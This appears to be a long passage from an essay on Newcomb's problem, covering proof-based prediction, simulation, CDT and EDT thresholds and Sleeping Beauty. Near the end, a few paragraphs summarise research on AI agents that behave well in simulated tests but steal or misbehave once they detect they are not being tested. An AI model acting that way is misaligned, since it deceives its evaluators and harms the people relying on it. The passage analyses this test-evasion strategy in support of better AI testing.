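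They end by suggesting that φ should preserve structure, so that similar states of T correspond to similar states of U. They have no exact definition of "similar", so the conjecture is not yet precise enough to prove.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not show that the predictor in Newcomb's problem must simulate you. The conjecture is about universal machines, which must reproduce the output of every program on every input. The predictor only has to forecast one choice by one person, and it may sometimes be wrong.

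### Prediction by proof

Programs that can read each other's code are the clearest examples of accurate prediction without simulation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study such programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The paper describes the version in which players can read each other's code as analogous to Newcomb's problem.

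One of the programs, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects if there isn't. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. As long as these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles the question. Let □X mean "X has a proof in Peano arithmetic". The theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □X → X, then it proves X. The axioms therefore prove □X → X only when they also prove X, even though □X → X just means that X is true if it has a proof.

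Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot cooperates, because that is what its code tells it to do. So □A → B, and for the same reason □B → A.
2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, A and B are both true.
3. If "A and B" has a proof, then A has a proof and so does B.
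4. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B). Peano arithmetic can prove this, because it follows from the two programs' code and elementary logic.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Both FairBots therefore have the proofs they need, and they cooperate. They don't have to be copies of each other. Barasz and colleagues point out that the argument still works if the two programs are written in different programming languages, or even use somewhat different axioms.

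Each FairBot predicts the other correctly without running it. If they tried to run each other, neither would ever finish. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. However, the two FairBots' proofs cannot both be complete records of each other's runs. If the first FairBot's proof were a complete record of the second's run, it would contain the proof that the second finds. If that proof were also a complete record of the first's run, it would contain the first's proof. Each proof would then be longer than the other, which is impossible.

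A FairBot that searches through all possible proofs might never stop. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers a version that searches only proofs up to length k. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough, but defect if k is too small for them to complete any proofs. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit value for "large enough" as an open problem, so nobody yet knows how practical this would be. The reasoning is secure because Duclaux and colleagues have formalised it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

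If the chooser in Newcomb's problem is a program, a predictor could use the same method and fill the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the program will take one box. It would never fill the box for a two-boxer, but it might leave the box empty for a one-boxer with complicated code. Suppose it finds a proof for a fraction q of one-boxers, and the chooser has no idea whether its own code is too complicated. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing if q is greater than 1/1,000.

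A predictor that cannot find a proof can still make an informed guess. Levine describes logical induction, which gives each mathematical statement a price, as if it were a stock, before anyone has proved or refuted it. The method sets prices so that no reasonably fast trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The price of "this program will take one box" then works as a probability, which improves as the method has more time to find proofs.

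### How people predict each other

People predict each other all the time without being able to read each other's code, and philosophers of mind disagree about how. According to theory-theory, you rely on a largely unconscious theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. In the 1980s, Jane Heal, Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman instead proposed simulation theory, in which you imagine yourself in the other person's position, apply your own decision-making to their beliefs and desires, and predict that they will do what you would decide to do.

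Heal argued that we cannot predict what someone will conclude from a theory alone, because almost anything might be relevant to their conclusion and nobody has a general theory of relevance. But you can often find out what seems relevant by thinking about the question yourself. Heal's argument is similar to Aaronson's "you-complete" argument, except that Heal was concerned with ordinary predictions, which are often wrong.

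Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols defended theory-theory by pointing to mistaken predictions that simulation should not produce. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own $1 lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who had been given one wanted $1.96. People who hear about the experiment usually don't expect such a gap. If they were running their own decision-making on the imagined situation, they should feel the same attachment to the ticket they had chosen. Simulation theorists reply that imagining choosing a ticket may be too different from actually choosing one. Nichols and Stich later adopted a mixed theory, in which people use simulation to predict what others will infer.

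The dispute over simulation theory is about how people actually predict each other, so it cannot show that simulation is the only method that would work. Even if the theory is right, your own mind would be only a rough replica, in Lewis's sense, of the person you are predicting, and nobody predicts even their friends with near-perfect accuracy.

### How well data predict individuals

Researchers can now use language models to test how well data alone can predict a person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a standard social survey as each of them. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer about 81% of the time. The model matched their answers roughly 69% of the time, or 85% as often as they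 matched their own. When the model had only demographic facts about each person, the 85% fell to 71%.

Extra detail helped less in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025), which reports 19 studies using models given extensive data about each participant. These models were about 75% accurate, but so were models given only demographic facts. The correlation between the detailed models' answers and those of the people they represented was only about 0.2. Much of the 75% therefore came from how people in general tend to answer. A predictor cannot rely on that in Newcomb's problem, where it has to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

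Another approach is to learn from people's past choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment.

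None of these studies was about Newcomb's problem, and survey questions often have more than two answers, so their accuracy figures do not translate directly into values of R. But they make Neal's category predictor look realistic, since it needs only a small advantage over guessing. They are also far below 0.9999. Participants in the first study matched their own answers from two weeks earlier only about 81% of the time, which suggests that a near-perfect predictor would need recent information about you, like the measurements in Neal's examination room.

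Prediction by language models is also hard to classify as either statistics or simulation. A model that answers as a particular person may reproduce some of that person's reasoning, or it may only have learned which answers occur together.

### Whether a predictor could copy your brain

A detailed simulation would require detailed measurements of a person's brain, and physics may limit how good those can be. In 1932, the physicist Niels Bohr suggested that investigating an animal's organs down to the role of single atoms would kill the animal. The no-cloning theorem in quantum mechanics shows that no procedure can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Aaronson asks whether this theorem or the uncertainty principle puts interesting limits on how well an outsider could scan, copy and predict a human brain. He considers this an unsolved scientific question because either answer is consistent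 with known physics and biology.

The no-cloning theorem would not matter if your choice depended only on larger features of your brain, such as how strongly its neurons are connected, because a predictor could measure those without copying any quantum states. But in some physical systems, tiny differences grow quickly. The paths of air molecules, for example, become unpredictable after a few collisions. If tiny differences in your brain could similarly grow until they changed your choice, the theorem would matter, because even an excellent simulation could gradually diverge from you.

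Aaronson separates two ways in which a choice might be unpredictable. In the first, the choice is random, but a predictor could know the probabilities. Weather is chaotic, but forecasters can still say reliably how likely it is to rain. If a predictor knew that you had a 90% chance of taking one box and couldn't learn anything more, it could be right about you at most 90% of the time. Aaronson is more interested in the second, stronger kind, in which nobody could even work out reliable probabilities.

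Either kind would be a bigger problem for simulators than for category predictors, which don't need the fine details. If physics rules out precise enough measurements, near-perfect prediction of people may be impossible by any method. Neal's claim that such prediction requires simulation could still be true, but no real predictor would be that accurate.

### Newcomb insurance

Neal usually says that simulation is necessary only for near-perfect accuracy. But he argues that some choices are so unstable that a predictor would need it even for an accuracy of 0.8. His example is the Newcomb insurance problem, which Ahmed devised to defend EDT. You take one box or both as usual, but before you look inside the opaque box, you must bet on whether the predictor was right about you. Ahmed used an opaque box with $100 or nothing and an empty transparent box. With the usual boxes and bets scaled up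 to match, the terms are:

- If you bet that the predictor was right, you win $250,000 if it was and lose $750,000 if it wasn't.
- If you bet that it was wrong, you win $750,000 if it was and lose $250,000 if it wasn't.

At an accuracy of 0.75, both bets are fair. Above that, betting that the predictor was right is better. Your total winnings are:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
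|---|---|---|
| One box, bet right | $1,250,000 | −$750,000 |
| One box, bet wrong | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Two boxes, bet right | $251,000 | $251,000 |
| Two boxes, bet wrong | $1,751,000 | −$249,000 |

Suppose you follow CDT and choose a complete plan at the start. You will reject "one box, bet right" because "two boxes, bet wrong" pays more whatever the predictor expected. You will also reject "two boxes, bet right" because "one box, bet wrong" always pays more. In both remaining plans, you bet that the prediction is wrong. Let p be your probability that the predictor expected one box. "One box, bet wrong" pays $750,000 for certain. "Two boxes, bet wrong" has an expected value of $2,000,000 × p − $249,000, which is more than $750,000 if p is above 0.4995.

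If the predictor's accuracy is 0.8 and you are about to take two boxes, you should think it probably expected this. So p is 0.2, taking two boxes is worth only $151,000, and you should switch to taking one box. But once you are about to take one box, p is 0.8, and taking two boxes is worth $1,351,000. You switch back, and the cycle repeats. Standard Newcomb problems do not have this instability, because CDT recommends two boxes whatever you think the predictor expected.

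To show how such a person would choose, Neal imagines a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. The number showing at the end is your choice. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but you cannot see the exact time. You keep changing your mind and pressing the button, so your choice depends on exactly when you last pressed it, which could depend on whether you were thinking about dinner or fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair.

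A category predictor has no hope of forecasting this. If your choice is effectively random and independent of the prediction, the predictor will be right with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

where q is the probability that you take one box. When p is 0.4995, this is within 0.0005 of one half for any value of q. To be right about you 80% of the time, the predictor would have to simulate your thoughts and surroundings in enough detail to forecast when you press the button.

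Not everyone would waver like this. At an accuracy of 0.8, a follower of EDT takes one box and bets that the predictor was right. This plan is worth $850,000 on average, and they have no reason to reconsider it. A follower of CDT can also settle on an answer by working backwards. They expect to bet that the predictor was right whichever boxes they take, so they only compare the two plans that end with that bet. They then take one box if they initially think the predictor probably expected it, and taking one box looks even better as they become more certain that they will do so. A category predictor might therefore predict 80% of all participants correctly. But the people who waver would know that this figure did not apply to them, so condition (k) would fail.

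The wavering can also stop if participants know that the predictor simulates them in detail. You may then be the simulation, and you can expect the other version of you to choose as you do. Suppose you are equally likely to be either version, and you expect the other one to take one box and bet that the predictor was right. If you do the same, the real person gets $1,250,000. The next best plan, taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong, averages $1,000,000. You therefore have no reason to change your mind, and a predictor could forecast your choice without simulating you. So Neal's example needs participants who do not know how the predictor works. But anyone who accepted his argument could infer from the advertised accuracy that the predictor simulates them.

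### When simulation is necessary

Whether a predictor needs to simulate an agent depends on how stable the agent's choice is and how accurate the predictor has to be. If someone would take one box after almost any train of thought, a predictor can be right about them without following their actual reasoning. A person who keeps changing their mind until time runs out is hard to predict with even 60% accuracy without a simulation. The more accurate the predictor has to be, the fewer such people it can misjudge.

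For human choosers, then, Neal's claim about near-perfect predictors is plausible, but it rests on how people deliberate, not on a theorem about computation. It would be false for people who had all firmly made up their minds years earlier and left good evidence of their decisions. It is also false for many computer programs, because a predictor that can prove what a program will do can be certain of its choice without running it.

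## How errors in a simulation change the best choice

A predictor that simulates you will sometimes be wrong. Under CDT, what you should do depends on what causes its mistakes as well as how often it makes them. For example, two predictors could each be right exactly half the time. The first runs a flawless simulation of you, loses the result, and tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque box. The second runs a simulation that deliberates as carefully as you do but reaches a different decision half the time, and it always uses the simulation's choice to decide whether to fill the box.

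You might be the simulation in either case. With the first predictor, nothing you do as the simulation affects what is in the box, so you should take both boxes. With the second, your choice as the simulation determines whether the real person finds a million dollars, so you should take one.

### A rule for followers of CDT

When Neal calculates that one-boxing gains $499,500, he assumes that you are as likely to be the simulation as the real person, that the simulation's choice fully determines what goes in the box, and that you care about the real person's money either way. You can relax all three assumptions at once. Let

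- P be the probability that you are the simulation,
- d be the amount by which one-boxing, if you are the simulation, raises the probability that the box is full, and
- w be the value you would put on a dollar for the real person if you were the simulation, as a fraction of its value to you if you were real.

The expected gain from one-boxing is then

P × d × w × $1,000,000 − (1 − P) × $1,000,

which is positive when

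P/(1 − P) × d × w > 1/1,000.

The first term, P/(1 − P), is the odds that you are the simulation. So a follower of CDT should take one box when the product of those odds, the effect of the simulation's choice, and the weight the simulation gives to the real person's payoff is greater than 1/1,000. This rule is a synthesis of particular cases worked out by Neal and by Cooper and colleagues. Neither paper states it in general.

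In Neal's case all three factors equal 1, so the product is a thousand times larger than it needs to be. The rule does not include the predictor's accuracy, R. If you follow CDT, errors matter only if they make you less likely to be the simulation or reduce the effect of the simulation's choice. Below, w is 1 unless stated otherwise.

### A predictor that simulates only some of the time

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin before doing anything else. If the coin lands tails, it simulates you and fills the box according to what the simulation chooses. If the coin lands heads, it fills the box at random. More generally, if it simulates you with probability s and otherwise guesses, its accuracy is

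R = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

When the predictor does simulate you, the simulation's choice fully determines what goes in the box, so d is 1. It is harder to work out the probability that you are the simulation. Cooper and colleagues point out that this is the Sleeping Beauty problem in another form. In that problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if tails, erasing her memory of each awakening. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

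Halfers answer one half, because she always knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. Thirders answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Similarly, there is one of you if the predictor guesses and two if it simulates. With a fair coin, a halfer has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation and a thirder has a 1/3 chance. The gain from one-boxing is therefore

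- for a halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250
- for a thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $332,667.

Thirders and halfers should both take one box. They disagree only when the predictor rarely simulates anyone. There are on average s simulated versions of you for each real one, so a thirder's odds of being the simulation are s to 1. A thirder therefore one-boxes if s is above 0.001, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5005, the same threshold as EDT. A halfer's probability of being the simulation is s/2, so the odds are s/(2 − s). These exceed 1/1,000, and the halfer one-boxes, only if s is above about 0.002.

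Between those thresholds, a halfer takes both boxes and earns less on average than a thirder, who takes one. If s is 0.0015, someone who always takes one box can expect $500 more than someone who always takes both, because the simulation is worth $1,500 to the one-boxer on average and the transparent box holds $1,000.

This is an instance of a general result. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proved that a thirder who follows CDT always maximises the payoff expected beforehand if the game is additive, and that a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. In an additive game, the effect of each choice on the total payoff does not depend on the other choices. Newcomb's problem with a single simulation is additive, because one choice adds or withholds $1,000,000 and the other adds or withholds $1,000. For a wider class of problems, *In memoryless Cartesian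 environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* shows that CDT with thirding always permits the best policy, but may also permit worse ones.

Conitzer does not think his result settles which beliefs are correct, because payoffs can be a poor guide to beliefs. In one of his examples, Beauty wakes exactly three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she assumes that she presses the same button on both other days, pressing Right today earns her $100 more than pressing Left, whether that button is Left or Right. A follower of CDT therefore always presses Right and gets $100 when she could have had $200, although nobody disputes what she should believe about the day. Conitzer then adds a coin toss that makes a different payment scheme apply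 1% of the time, and shows that Beauty would earn more if she wrongly believed that it applied 99% of the time.

That kind of trouble arises because the three choices in Conitzer's example interact, unlike the two in this Newcomb problem. The halfer's loss here is therefore better evidence against combining halfing with CDT than it would be in Conitzer's example. It is weaker evidence against halfing itself, because a halfer can avoid the loss by following EDT instead. An evidential halfer assigns probability s to the predictor having simulated them, and reasons that the simulation made the same choice they do. They expect one-boxing to gain them $999,000 if there was a simulation and lose them $1,000 if there wasn't, so they one-box when s is above 0.001.

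An evidential thirder does worse. Thirding gives extra weight to the possibility that the predictor simulated you, because there would then be two of you, and EDT also counts the choices of both. The threshold drops to about 0.0005, so at s = 0.0007 an evidential thirder takes one box and loses $300 on average. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), which studies games whose players forget earlier moves, accordingly defines one kind of solution using CDT with thirding and another using EDT with a version of halfing.

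### A faithful simulation with a careless record

Now suppose the predictor always simulates you, and the simulation always chooses as you do, but the assistant who fills the box sometimes misreads the result. There is always one simulation and one real person, so halfers and thirders agree that the odds are even. But if you are the simulation and take one box, the box is full only with probability R, and if you take both, it is full with probability 1 − R. So d is 2R − 1, and CDT recommends one box when

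2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 0.5005.

This is the same threshold as in EDT, and it also holds if the assistant makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. If the predictor is right about a fraction R₁ of one-boxers and R₂ of two-boxers, then d = R₁ + R₂ − 1, and the average of R₁ and R₂ has to exceed 0.5005, as in Lewis's version of the EDT calculation.

At an accuracy of 0.75, one-boxing gains $249,500 under CDT, half the $499,000 it gains under EDT, because CDT counts only one of the two choices.

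The careless assistant also makes halfing look stranger. Suppose the predictor always runs the simulation, then tosses a coin, and on heads discards the result and fills the box at random. An outside observer couldn't distinguish this predictor from one that tosses the coin first and runs the simulation only on tails. The real person's prospects are the same in both cases, whatever they decide, and so are a thirder's thresholds. But if the coin is weighted so that the predictor uses the simulation only 0.15% of the time, a halfer who follows CDT takes one box when the predictor always runs the simulation, and both boxes when it runs the simulation only on tails.

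### A simulation that chooses differently

In Neal's model, errors occur because the two versions of you sometimes decide differently. The odds are then even and d is 1, so CDT recommends taking one box at any accuracy, even if the two versions almost always disagree.

Neal's version of EDT gives the same answer whenever R is above zero, even when two-boxing has the higher average payoff among real participants. If R is one half, for example, real one-boxers would average $500,000 and real two-boxers $501,000. Those averages leave out the simulated participants, whose choices determine whether the money is in the box. If you were certain that you were real, under EDT you would compare only the averages for real participants and take both boxes unless R was above 0.5005. Neal's calculation differs because it includes the possibility that you are one of the simulated participants.

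### Whether a poor simulation could be you

Neal doubts that a simulation could be so good that you cannot tell whether you are it, yet be right only 70% of the time. If he is correct, low accuracy is evidence that the simulation is too crude for you to be it, and the odds in the rule fall along with the accuracy.

But he also argues that even a slight inaccuracy could lead the simulated person to a different choice, if the real person's decision depends on exactly when a thought or feeling occurs. In Aaronson's story, a person counts the letters in some childhood memories and takes one box if the total is odd. A simulation that got everything right except for one miscounted letter would make the opposite choice. If it miscounted half the time, it would predict this person no better than a coin toss, although its experience of deliberating might be almost identical to theirs. Conversely,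 a few lines of code could predict a stubborn one-boxer very well without resembling their thoughts at all, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether you could be the simulation.

It is more useful to ask when the error occurs. Cooper and colleagues consider a woman, Dorothea, who takes a drug while making a decision. With probability 0.2 the drug confuses her and she chooses at random; otherwise it doesn't affect her reasoning. They suggest modelling the drugged Dorothea as a process that simulates the clear-headed one with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a coin.

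You can treat a faulty simulation in the same way. If it breaks down half the time and produces gibberish followed by a random choice, its accuracy is 0.75. Because you are thinking coherently, you know you are not a broken simulation. For a thirder, the odds that you are a working one are 1 to 2, the same as when the predictor tossed a coin to decide whether to simulate you.

If the simulation instead reasons perfectly and its hand then slips, the slip has the same effect as the assistant's misreading. It reduces the effect of your decision without changing the odds that you are the simulation. CDT recommends one box regardless of accuracy only if both versions of you reason coherently, reach different decisions and act on them. An error could also mix these kinds, and someone whose reasoning has gone wrong may still feel that they are thinking clearly. In that case, feeling that you are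 thinking clearly is weaker evidence that you are not the faulty simulation.

### A simulation that knows what it is

The predictor might make a different mistake and build a simulation in which the simulated person can tell they are simulated. For example, the simulated boxes might have no weight. A simulated person who notices this and wants the real person to be rich takes one box, so the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real version of that box. The real person lifts the boxes, finds that they have weight, and takes both, leaving with $1,001,000 after the predictor wrongly predicted they would take one.

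CDT and EDT agree here. The simulated person is certain of being the simulation, so their odds in the rule are infinite, while the real person's are zero. Under EDT, the real person's choice is no longer evidence about the prediction, because the simulation responded to something the real person did not observe. Condition (k) fails because the real person knows that the predictor will be wrong about them if they take both boxes.

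*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a less artificial example. An AI agent that manages someone's money can invest it, which is worth 1 to the agent, or steal it, which is worth 3. The owner first runs the agent once in a simulation and hands over the money only if it invests there. If the agent cannot tell whether it is in the simulation, it gets 1 by always investing and 0 by always stealing. If it can tell, it invests in the simulation, steals in reality and gets 3, so the owner learns nothing from the simulation.

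A follower of CDT might instead be certain of being real because they are conscious and believe that no simulation could be, but the result is different. If they are right, the simulation is a zombie that goes through the same steps, concludes that it must be real, and takes both boxes. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and the follower of CDT gets $1,000. Being sure that you are real brings you the extra money only if the simulation behaves differently because it is not real.

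Clues may also fail to appear. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model of this kind, in which an AI system either sees proof of whether it is in a test or sees nothing informative. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that 99% of simulated participants notice a giveaway, and that real participants never see one. If you have noticed nothing, you are probably real, but the odds that you are the simulation are still 1 in 100. That is ten times what the rule requires for taking one box, so you should take one box. Someone who took both boxes whenever they noticed nothing would average $991,000, because 1% of the time their simulation would also notice nothing and take both. Taking both would be the better policy only if more than 99.9% of simulated participants noticed a giveaway.

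If the clues appear only in reality, they help the chooser more reliably. Suppose a tenth of real participants see proof that they are real and no simulated participant ever does. You can take both boxes if you see the proof and one box otherwise. Your simulated counterpart then always takes one box, so the $1,000,000 is always there, and you get $1,000,100 on average. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues find a similar strategy in their model, where an AI system with bad aims behaves well unless it sees proof that nobody is testing it. More tests do not help to catch such a system, because it never misbehaves in a test.

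A predictor with a good record has presumably avoided these problems, at least if its participants would exploit them. Whether it could is partly a practical matter. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, argue that it is possible in principle when the simulated agent is an AI, because the agent receives everything it knows about its surroundings as a stream of bits, which an operator could reproduce in a simulation. They expect this to become much harder as the agent interacts more with the outside world. Someone could easily fool a program that only has to output the size of a donation, but they would need to imitate a bank's website to fool one that makes the payment from its owner's account. Neal's deliberation room is isolated, which would make the predictor's task easier, but it would still have to imitate a human body and everything the participant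 could touch.

### When you do not know the method

The calculations so far, like Neal's, assume that you know how the predictor works. Neal sets aside the case where you only suspect that the predictor simulates you.

Suppose you think there is a probability c that the predictor runs a faithful simulation, and that otherwise it predicts from categories. This case has the same form as the predictor that simulates with probability s, except that the probability describes your uncertainty instead of a coin flip. Under CDT, a thirder should take one box if c is above 0.1%, and a halfer should if c is above about 0.2%. Under EDT, you should take one box if R is above 0.5005 and condition (k) holds, regardless of how you think the predictor works. The two theories therefore conflict only if you are almost certain that the predictor is not simulating you, or have some other reason to think that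 you are not the simulation or that, if you were, you would not care about the real person.

This affects Neal's advice to take both boxes from a category predictor. A participant in his town of Norwegians and Italians can follow it safely, because nobody today can simulate a brain. But if the predictor is Nozick's graduate student from another planet, a participant would need unusual confidence to put the chance of simulation below one in a thousand.

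*The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) describes a related uncertainty, in which you do not know whether the predictor has already decided whether to fill the box or will wait to see what you choose. If it is waiting, one-boxing gains you $999,000 because your choice causes it to fill the box. If it has already acted, one-boxing costs you $1,000. Considering only these two possibilities, CDT recommends one-boxing if the chance that the predictor is waiting exceeds 0.1%, even if you are certain that you are not a simulation.

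Several doubts can apply at once, and the rule multiplies them. Suppose you think functionalism has a 5% chance of being true, and there is an independent 5% chance that the predictor simulates people. Suppose also that you would care half as much about the real person's money if you were the simulation. For a thirder, the product is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00125, which is just enough for one-boxing. For a halfer, it is about half that, which is too little, so they should take both boxes.

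Neal also mentions the worry that a predictor that can simulate you might never play the game with anyone real, which he says would be a major concern in reality. A follower of CDT who cares only about the real person's winnings can ignore this possibility, because if there is no real participant, neither choice gains or loses any money.

### How much depends on the size of the prize

If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the product in the rule would have to exceed one in ten. The table gives the conditions for one-boxing in each case, for someone who would care fully about the real person's winnings. It combines EDT with halfing where the two rules for self-locating belief differ.

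| Source of error | CDT, $1,000,000 prize | CDT, $10,000 prize | EDT, $1,000,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor simulates with probability s and otherwise guesses | s > 0.001 (thirding) or 0.002 (halfing) | s > 0.1 (thirding) or 0.18 (halfing) | s > 0.001, so R > 0.5005 |
| The simulation is faithful, but the assistant misreads it | R > 0.5005 | R > 0.55 | R > 0.5005 |
| The simulation sometimes chooses differently | Any R | Any R | Any R above 0 |
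| The simulation knows what it is | One box if simulated, both if real | One box if simulated, both if real | One box if simulated, both if real |
| You do not know the method | Chance of simulation > 0.1% (thirding) or 0.2% (halfing) | Chance of simulation > 10% (thirding) or 18% (halfing) | R > 0.5005 |

With the smaller prize, the cause of the errors matters over a much wider range of accuracies. At R = 0.54, a follower of CDT should take both boxes if the errors come from an assistant misreading the simulation, but one box if they come from the simulation itself sometimes choosing differently. At R = 0.57, if the predictor simulates 14% of the time and otherwise guesses, thirders take one box and halfers take both.

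*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning agents on a predictor of the same form as this one. The predictor reads the agent's policy, and if the agent one-boxes with probability p, it predicts one-boxing with probability (2R − 1) × p + (1 − R). A predictor that copies the agent's choice with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise tosses a coin would predict one-boxing with the same probability. Because the prizes are in a ratio of ten to one, one-boxing is the better policy when R is above 0.55.

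The result for a simulation that reasons coherently but sometimes decides differently holds up best. The product in the rule is 1 in that case, so CDT recommends one box as long as the opaque box could hold more than the transparent one. The argument from an unknown method is much more fragile. With a $10,000 prize, a 5% chance that functionalism is true and a 5% chance of simulation are far too low to justify taking one box. Even if you raised both to 50% and would still care half as much about the real person, the product would be 0.125 for a thirder, who should take one box by a narrow margin, and about 0.07 for a halfer, who should take both.

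## Several simulations, randomised choices and dependence that is not simulation

A predictor that cannot measure your brain perfectly has a reason to simulate you more than once. Neal suggests that it would run the simulation several times, filling in the unmeasured details at random each time, and predict the choice made in most runs. Suppose you are certain to take one box, and each run gets this right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The majority of three runs is then right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If the simulation were deterministic, every run would be the same, so repeating it would not help.

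The runs might also disagree because you choose at random. If you take one box with probability 0.8, a single run that randomises as you do matches your choice 68% of the time, and the majority of three such runs matches it about 74% of the time. More runs could not raise this above 80%, because the predictor cannot foresee the outcome of your own randomising.

### Randomising against a predictor

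Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise. Neal considers this restriction unmotivated, like penalising people for using logarithms while they deliberate. But without it, the predictor's accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart will be right 80% of the time. But once you have settled on 0.8, you can work out that the box is full. The prediction is then certain to be right if you take one box and wrong if you take both, so condition (k) fails. Neal proposes a weaker condition for such cases, that nothing you know should change your overall probability that the prediction is correct. Here that probability is still 0.8, because you do not yet know what you will take.

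Aaronson suggested a different rule: the predictor works out the probability p that you will take one box, then fills the opaque box with probability p. As Neal notes, EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the original conflict remains. But if you chose by tossing a fair coin, the predictor would match your choice only half the time.

### Three simulations and eight cents

Neal works out what you should do if you know that the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. The real person and the three simulated ones all take one box with probability p, and each randomises independently. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

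q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real person's expected payoff is

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

Always taking one box gives the real person exactly $1,000,000. But the opaque box stays full even if one simulation takes both boxes, so a small chance of two-boxing costs very little. Let e be that chance, 1 − p. The real person gains an average of $1,000 × e from the transparent box. The opaque box is empty only if at least two simulations take both boxes, which has a probability of about 3e² when e is small. The net gain is therefore about $1,000 × e − $3,000,000 × e², which is largest when e is 1/6,000.

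The exact condition is p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, which gives p ≈ 0.99983. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box. With a $10,000 prize, the gain would be about $8. With only one simulation, randomising would gain nothing, because any increase in the probability of two-boxing would lower the probability of a full box by the same amount.

You also have no reason to abandon this policy while you are deliberating. You could be any of the four people, so you have a 1/4 chance of being the real one. If you are a simulation, your choice changes the prediction only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from taking one box instead of both is therefore

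3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This gain is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6,000, so at the best value of p you are content with whichever choice your randomising produces. If p were slightly higher, the gain would be negative and you would want to take both boxes more often, while if p were slightly lower, you would want to take one box more often. Neal points out that EDT and CDT agree on this calculation, because your beliefs about the other versions of you depend on p and not on the outcome of your own randomising.

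By the same formula, CDT also permits a much worse result, in which you take both boxes every time and the real person gets only $1,000. If you expect every version of you to take both boxes, p is zero and the other two simulations always agree, so nothing you do as a simulation can change the prediction. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. You would have to be almost certain that the other versions will take both boxes, because one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once you think each has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking one box. Still, for CDT to recommend one-boxing, there must be some chance that you are a simulation whose choice is decisive.

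### Whether all the copies are one chooser

Some people defend one-boxing by saying that you and your simulations are one person, who must make the same choice each time. Neal thinks the three-simulation case refutes this, since you do best when you and your simulations occasionally make different choices.

It refutes the claim that all the versions must take the same boxes, but they can still share a policy, and Neal's calculation assumes that they all use the same p. Someone who treats the four as a single chooser picking one p for all of them would also get 0.99983.

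The advantage also disappears if the versions cannot randomise independently. Neal mentions that you could randomise in your head, for example by taking one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. A faithful simulation would add up the same digits and get the same answer. If all four versions always got the same result, taking one box with probability 0.99983 would be worth about $999,833, which is $167 less than taking it every time.

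### The absentminded driver

Economists found similar effects in a problem that has no predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second exit off a motorway to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

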